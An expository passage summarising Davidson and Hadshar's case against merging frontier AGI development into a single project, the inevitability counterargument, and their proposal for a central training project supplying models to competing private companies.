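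Davidson and Hadshar's main argument against a merger is that it would remove many of the people able to notice and resist an abuse of power. No competitor would have similar expertise, so a hidden loyalty would be harder to find. Customers would have nowhere else to go, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to anyone. It would also work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could. A merged project could have rules against all this, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt the project would keep obeying them once it was powerful enough to refuse.

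People who favour a merger sometimes reply that one will happen anyway, so it is better to plan it well now. Training may become too expensive for more than one project, the leader may become impossible to catch, or the government may take over for security reasons. Davidson and Hadshar agree that there may be fewer projects but not that there must be only one. For example, if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make money. A government could also keep the leader from getting too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of older models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

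They would rather improve whichever arrangement the world ends up with than push for a merger. One of their suggestions combines a central project with competing private companies. The central project would train the largest models, test them for safety, and give the companies access to models nearly as good as its best. The companies would adapt these models and compete to sell them. This would end the race in the most expensive stage of training and still leave customers with a choice. However, the central project would have its best models before anyone else, so somebody outside it would need enough access to know what the models could do and enough authority to make the project share them.
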